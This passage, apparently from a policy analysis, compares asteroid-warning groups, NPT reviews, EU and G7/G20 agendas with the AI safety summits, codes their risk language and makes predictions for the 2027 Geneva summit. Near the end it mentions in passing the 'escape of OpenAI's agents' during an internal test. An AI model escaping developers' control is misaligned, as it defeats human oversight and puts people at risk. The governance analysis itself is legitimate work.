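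The proposals were also cheap. Governments had agreed that the recommendations should be carried out at "no cost", according to a statement published by the Secure World Foundation (2014), so participating observatories and space agencies use their own budgets. Both groups are independent of the UN but report to its subcommittee every year. By early 2025 the warning network had 61 signatories from 28 countries, and the planning group had 19 members, with the UN's space office as its secretariat.

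### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The two groups had agreed in advance when to act. The network warns governments if an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. The planning group considers missions if an object larger than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years.

A telescope in Chile first reported asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Three centres calculated its path independently, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a warning once they agreed that the chance of an impact in December 2032 had passed 1%. The network's notice of 29 January, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), put the chance at 1.3% and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres. An impact could have caused blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. According to Kofler, in *Near Earth Asteroids*, no asteroid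 had met the criteria for a warning before. Kofler works for the UN's space office and is describing her own organisation's success, but the network's dated notices support her account of events.

The planning group met in Vienna a week later. It had been running an exercise with a hypothetical asteroid since August 2024, and its members already met online every week. They decided that it was "too early to take immediate action" and continued monitoring, according to the meeting summary (Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, 2025).

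The estimated chance of impact then rose to 3.1% on 18 February before falling to 0.004%, or about 1 in 26,000, by 23 February. Such a rise and fall is normal. Astronomers begin with a wide range of possible positions for the asteroid on the day it passes, and Earth occupies a small part of it. As new observations narrow the range, Earth fills more of it and the probability rises. Once the range no longer includes Earth, the probability collapses. Governments had been told in the first warning that a drop was more likely than a further rise. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) closed the case on 24 February, less than four weeks after it opened.

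This was a good test of detection and communication, but it was politically easy because nobody had to pay for a deflection mission or accept that a failed deflection might move the impact from one country to another. Lawyers advising the planning group have been studying responsibility and liability, but funding for their coordinator ran out in August 2024.

The agreed thresholds are the most useful precedent for AI, since ministers in Seoul promised similar ones for frontier models and never produced them. Agreeing on them is much easier for asteroids, however, because observatories in many countries can check one another's measurements, the result is a single probability, and no company earns money from the asteroid.

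### The treaty reviews that keep failing

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has far stronger legal foundations than the asteroid groups. It has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and those that have them promise to pursue disarmament. The parties review the treaty every five years, though the pandemic delayed the 2020 conference until 2022. They last agreed on a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

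*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) explains that a different dispute prevented agreement at each of the NPT review conferences in 2015, 2022 and 2026. In 2015 the United States objected to plans for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia rejected references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. In May 2026, according to diplomats, the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it.

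The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had cut the draft from 13 pages to eight to try to make it acceptable to everyone. The cuts removed a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The need for unanimity weakened the text, as it did at the AI summits, but here the governments did not agree even on the shortened draft.

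The American delegate said the world might have seen "the end of the relevancy of the Review Conference process". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, replied in effect that the parties' legal obligations remain. IAEA inspections also do not depend on a final document. VietnamPlus' *11th NPT Review Conference under Vietnam’s Presidency concludes* reports that the parties adopted arrangements for the next cycle, which runs from a preparatory meeting in 2028 to a conference in 2031. Governments are therefore still committed to discussing disarmament even though they cannot agree about it, but three failures in a row may persuade some to send less senior people or stop preparing seriously.

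### The cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Schedule | Staff | Money | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Security Summits | Obama's initiative of 2009 | Every two years until 2016 | National officials only | Each country paid for its own pledges | None from the summits themselves |
| Pandemics | SARS, Ebola and COVID-19 | Yearly health assembly | WHO | Members' dues and donations | Reporting and basic capacities; the new agreement is not in force |
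| Asteroids | Expert proposals, helped by Chelyabinsk | Yearly reports to a UN subcommittee | A small UN secretariat and space agency staff | Agencies' own budgets | None |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Fear in the 1960s that more countries would get the bomb | Review every five years | UN officials; IAEA inspectors | Shared conference costs and the IAEA budget | Binding |
| Ozone | Scientific warnings from 1974 | Yearly | Own secretariat | A fund that donors refill every three years | Binding limits |
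| Climate change | Scientific warnings in the 1980s | Yearly | Own secretariat | Climate finance, which donors often cut | Reports and pledges, but not meeting the targets |
| AI summits | ChatGPT and expert warnings in 2023 | Irregular | No permanent staff | Mostly the host | None |

The asteroid groups have lasted more than ten years without a treaty or any other legal duty, and with very little money, probably because the work is cheap, agencies would do much of it anyway, and nobody gains from blocking it. AI safety institutes share some of these advantages when they test models and compare methods. But limits on frontier AI would burden companies and countries, as disarmament does, and an informal technical group could not make them accept those limits.

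Of the efforts in the table, the Nuclear Security Summits most resemble the AI summits, with voluntary promises and no permanent staff. They achieved more than the AI summits have so far, partly because a country could remove a known quantity of uranium and be finished. A government that makes one frontier model safer has to start again with the next model, often within months.

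## What predicts whether a summit keeps the risk on its agenda

The history of the AI summits and of older negotiations points to six conditions that anyone can check before a summit opens. Catastrophic risk should be more likely to stay on the agenda if:

- an alarming event happened recently
- the host does not expect to lose investment or business by stressing danger
- few states take part
- the US government supports work on the subject
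- a scheduled report or review brings the subject back
- permanent staff prepare the meetings

Four AI summits are too few to test all this, but researchers have studied other series with many more meetings.

### What the European Council kept and dropped

The heads of the EU's governments meet several times a year as the European Council and publish conclusions. Alexandrova Petrova's *Agenda Setting in the European Council* (2014) reprints her study, with Marcello Carammia and Arco Timmermans, of 112 sets of conclusions from 1975 to 2010. Coders sorted more than 40,000 sentences and parts of sentences into 21 policy topics, and the researchers measured how each topic's share changed from year to year.

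Foreign affairs, the economy and the EU's own governance took up almost half of the text and never disappeared. Most of the other 18 topics dropped out several times, and a topic's share often fell by 30% to 80%. By this standard, it was not unusual for leaders in New Delhi to drop a specialist subject like catastrophic risk. According to the study, leaders may also drop a topic because they have passed it to another institution for detailed work.

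They also measured how widely leaders spread their attention, using entropy. If *p* is a topic's share of the text, entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the topics. It is zero when leaders discuss a single topic and 3.04 when all 21 topics get equal shares. The trend rose from below 2 to above 2.5, roughly equivalent to going from seven equally discussed topics to twelve. The researchers link this rise with the EU's growing responsibilities. Attention sometimes narrowed again, most sharply in 1987, when leaders were arguing about budgets and farm spending.

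As the EU took in many new members over these years, its leaders became less likely to drop a topic completely. The researchers suggest that enlargement made drastic cuts to the agenda politically harder. This is some evidence against the idea that larger summits drop topics, although leaders also met more often, which made room for more topics.

Until December 2009, member countries took turns chairing the European Council for six months each. Alexandrova Petrova and Timmermans examined 25 of these terms between 1976 and 2008 to see whether the chair could impose its own priorities. They compared the Council's conclusions with the annual policy speeches of five governments (Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain). Each government's priorities partly matched the European agenda, but holding the chair made no significant difference to the match.

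At the AI summits, by contrast, France and India both changed the subject when they hosted. A likely reason for the difference is that a European Council chair inherits unfinished items and works under a norm of neutrality, which the permanent secretariat of the EU's Council set out in a handbook. This supports permanent staff as a predictor, but only indirectly, because the study did not compare the European Council with a body that has no staff. The study's topics were also so broad that its figures would not have changed if a chair had turned a discussion of technology from its dangers to its benefits, as more or less happened at the AI summits.

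Alexandrova Petrova also studied which events reach the European Council. Leaders discussed only 134 (2.5%) of the 5,353 disasters, terrorist attacks and armed conflicts she listed from 1975 to 2012. They were significantly more likely to discuss man-made events and events in neighbouring countries. In a separate count, the Council's conclusions mentioned 114 events a total of 257 times, so leaders discussed an event at just over two meetings on average. The Council issued two to five sets of conclusions a year, so most events had probably left the agenda within about a year.

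### How the G20 and G7 agendas widened

G20 leaders first met in November 2008 to deal with the financial crisis, and held five summits in two years. *Strengthening cooperation for a changing world* (Bradford and Coulibaly, 2025) describes how the agenda widened as the crisis eased. South Korea added development in late 2010, and France added social protection a year later. From about 2012, climate change, health, jobs, energy and eventually AI took up more of the agenda.

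The AI summits have followed much the same path, except that the G20 never stopped discussing finance. Finance ministers and central bank governors had held their own series of meetings since 1999. Each host also works with the previous host and the next one, and other members expect it to continue inherited priorities as well as add its own. Bradford and Coulibaly wrote a history, so they cannot show how much each arrangement mattered. They published it with Brookings, which had helped prepare some of the early summits, and they take a favourable view of the G20. But they leave open how much of the G20's early success came from the urgency of the crisis.

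The G7 is organized more like the AI summits. It has no permanent secretariat, and the presiding country sets the themes, according to G7 G20 Documents' *About G7*. The G7 Research Group, which tracks summit promises, counted 14 commitments in 1975, 698 in 2023 and 469 in 2024. A subject can rise and fall quickly in such a forum. *G7 performance on gender equality*, published in G7 France: The Évian Summit, reports that gender equality accounted for 6% of the words in G7 communiqués from 1975 to 2025, but 45% in 2017. By 2026 it was at risk of losing its prominence.

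A companion article in *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, "G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation", found that digital subjects made up 43% of the leaders' text in 2025, the highest figure it gives. Yet that summit's statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". A useful measure therefore has to count attention to AI's dangers separately from attention to AI in general.

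*Comparing clubs* (Olsen, Zusman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether small groups agree on stronger texts. It used a dictionary of terms for strong commitments, soft commitments and mere acknowledgements to compare two decades of environmental documents from the G7 and the G20, adjusting for each document's length. The G7's language was generally stronger. But its members are much more alike than the G20's in income and political system, and that similarity may explain the difference better than the group's small size does.

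### The four summits, coded

No event before July 2026 really meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event, so the table counts time from the last widely publicised alarm, the statement on extinction of 30 May 2023. A stricter coding would put "none" in that column for all four summits. The host's aims come from what its leaders and organisers said before the summit. The last column gives the combined rate of the four risk words per thousand words of summit text.

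| Summit | Months since last alarm | What the host hoped to gain | States taking part | US government | Scheduled report or review | Permanent staff | Risk words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 5 | Leadership on AI safety | 28 | Supportive | None | None | 29.1 |
| Seoul | 12 | A place among the top three AI powers | About 28 | Supportive | Interim scientific report; progress on Bletchley Park promises | None | 22.0 |
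| Paris | 20 | A stronger AI industry and more independence | Almost 100 | Opposed | First full scientific report | None | 6.3 |
| New Delhi | 33 | A market for Indian AI services and wider access | About 118 | Opposed | Second full scientific report | None | 0 |

The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, twenty months after the extinction statement, with delegations expected from almost 100 countries. France's press kit gave far more space to the country's strengths in AI than to safety, a fairly clear sign of the host's priorities. Scientists had delivered their full report in January, but nothing obliged the summit to respond to it, and there was no permanent staff to press for a response.

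The entry for the United States is the hardest to settle, because "opposed" doesn't describe the government's position during most of the preparation. The government was supportive when France chose the summit's themes, but a new administration took office during the drafting, and the government was opposed by the time the summit opened.

### Why four summits cannot identify a cause

Four summits are too few to determine how much each of the six predictors matters. An equation with a starting value and a weight for each predictor would have seven unknowns, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit the four results perfectly. American opposition would matter a great deal in some of those sets and not at all in others.

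None of the summits had permanent staff, so staffing cannot explain the differences between them. Testing this predictor requires a comparison with other bodies, such as the ozone meetings. Scheduled reports became more substantial even as attention fell. A report probably does little to hold leaders' attention if they are free to ignore it, but there is no good reason to think the reports caused the decline.

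Several of the other predictors changed at about the same time. This problem is worst for the months since the last alarm, which are counted from the same date for every summit and so only measure the passing of time. Anything else that rose steadily between 2023 and 2026, such as the abilities of AI models, would fit equally well. An unrelated number has a one in twelve chance of ranking the four summits in the same order as the risk words, or the reverse, because there are 24 possible orders. Someone who tried a dozen such numbers should expect about one to match.

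Comparing pairs of summits is more useful. Bletchley Park and Seoul had the same invitation list and the same US administration, and the rate fell only from 29.1 to 22.0 under a new host, with Britain as co-host. The largest fall came between Seoul and Paris, but the host, the number of states and the American position all changed too. Only the order of events helps separate these factors, since France had changed its approach before Trump's election. Paris and New Delhi were alike on most predictors, and both had low rates.

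The best-controlled comparison is within the Seoul summit, which had the same hosts on both days. The ministers used risk words more often than the leaders had the day before, although the ministers were the larger group. This suggests that a larger group need not produce a weaker text, but ministers may also write in more detail than leaders do.

### Meetings called to discuss safety

The rate of risk words was almost four times as high in the Paris Call of November 2026 as in the text from the 2025 Paris summit. The comparison is flawed, even though President Macron hosted both meetings, because he convened the second to discuss safety, and governments that disliked the subject could stay away or decline to sign. The United Nations and Barbados also chose AI safety as the subject of the Bridgetown summit. Meetings like these would produce texts full of risk words even if most governments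 had no interest in the subject.

Statisticians call this a selection problem, because the way the meetings came about determines much of the result. The autumn meetings show that some governments cared enough to organise them. But testing whether the summit series has returned to catastrophic risk requires a meeting that would have taken place anyway, with a host free to choose another subject.

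Geneva meets both conditions. The Swiss government chose the city on 25 June 2025, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025), more than a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. The government wanted to present Switzerland as a research and innovation hub and to make human rights one focus of the summit.

### What Switzerland has planned for Geneva

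The government set the summit's direction on 12 August 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That was about a month after the break-in and before the diplomacy of September. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, to use AI for prosperity and progress and to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The office says the framework is open enough to accommodate new developments.

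A summit about the safe "use" of AI could miss dangers like the escape of OpenAI's agents, which happened during an internal test, before anyone had put them to use. ICTjournal, however, describes the second priority as covering the development of AI too.

Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will direct the preparations as the Swiss government's delegate. Her experience running a large international scientific organisation may make her more receptive to scientific warnings than another host's envoy would be, but she has to carry out objectives that ministers have set. Three federal departments will share most of the work, led by the one responsible for communications. The team is capable, but it is a national one, and nothing requires it to continue after the summit.

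The government seems to accept that the budget of nearly 6 million francs is small. The Swiss Federal Council (2026) said in January that third-party contributions would supplement public money. According to ICTjournal, sponsors may not influence the strategy, the official agenda or the political results. That rule should prevent the most obvious kind of company influence, but the government could still want the same things as companies.

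Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, said at a preparatory event in September that the most important goal was to show that "Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects", according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). The event's organiser, an official partner of the summit, plans a large side event and a Swiss AI Action Plan (digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*). Rösti also said that no country acting alone could answer many of the open questions about regulating AI.

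His remarks on danger have so far concerned risks other than mass harm in the sense that the Bletchley Park governments meant. In July, speaking for about forty countries, he named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, La Télé reported. He also wanted everyone, including developing countries, to have a part in AI, which suggests a guest list closer to New Delhi's than to Bletchley Park's.

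There is pressure within Switzerland for a more ambitious summit. In *Parldigi direkt*, Gerhard Andrey (2026), a Green member of parliament, calls for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like the ones that exist for nuclear energy and dangerous chemicals. He also wants independent testing, because developers still mostly check their own models. He says the government was hesitant at first but now supports a motion from all the parliamentary groups that asks for a more ambitious summit and the money to pay for it. Andrey is promoting his own motion, so he may be overstating how far the government has moved.

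His argument shows how Switzerland's economic interest could favour safety. He thinks Geneva could do for AI what Basel does for banking rules, and that a Swiss institute could test models for the world. Switzerland has no AI developer comparable to Mistral to protect, and it could sell trust and precision. Britain made a similar calculation in 2023, when Sunak hoped to make it the home of AI safety regulation.

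### Predictions for June 2027

| Predictor | Geneva's position | What it implies | Wording in support | Wording against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent alarm | 11 months since the July break-in | Some attention to loss of control | A reference to AI incidents or escaped agents | No mention of either |
| Host's stake | Investment, but also a reputation for trust | General language, perhaps with support for testing | "Trustworthy" AI without named dangers | Thresholds or limits that could deter developers |
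| Number of states | Probably around 100 or more | A vague text | "Security aspects" left unspecified | Severe risks named in a widely endorsed text |
| US government | Opposed to global governance of AI | A weak text or no American signature | "Voluntary" repeated throughout | American endorsement of a text that names loss of control |
| Report or review | New findings likely, but no known duty to respond | Little effect | Findings "noted" or left out | A response to particular findings |
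| Permanent staff | None | No protection for old promises | Silence about Seoul | A check on the Seoul commitments |

Geneva will be more informative than another summit in early 2026 would have been, because the predictors no longer all suggest the same outcome. The last alarm will be about as recent as it was at Seoul, but the guest list and the American position will probably resemble New Delhi's. If the Geneva text discusses loss of control plainly, that would show that recent events can outweigh a large guest list and American reluctance. If it does not, the events of 2026 probably changed what willing governments say among themselves more than what the whole group will sign.

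The Geneva text will probably use risk words more often than the Paris statement (6.3 per thousand words) but less often than Seoul's (22.0), and it will probably mention human control at least once. New incidents in the spring could push the rate higher. It could fall back close to zero if the United States insists on a text it finds acceptable, or if Switzerland prioritizes the number of signatures.

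A fair reading of a summit text would count only the sentences that connect frontier AI with mass harm, misuse or loss of control. Counting words such as "safety" would not be enough, because a text on safety in schools or hospitals could score well without mentioning catastrophic risk. The reading should also check whether the text gives someone a task and a deadline. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) says participants in an early Swiss consultation were already frustrated with summits that produce principles and do not implement them.

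Switzerland has an unusually good opportunity to set such a deadline. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reported that Switzerland prepared its bid in close cooperation with India and already knows that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. The three countries could therefore coordinate much as successive G20 hosts do. A written request for named officials to bring proposals for risk thresholds to the 2028 summit would be stronger evidence that catastrophic risk is returning to the agenda than repeated use of the word "risk".
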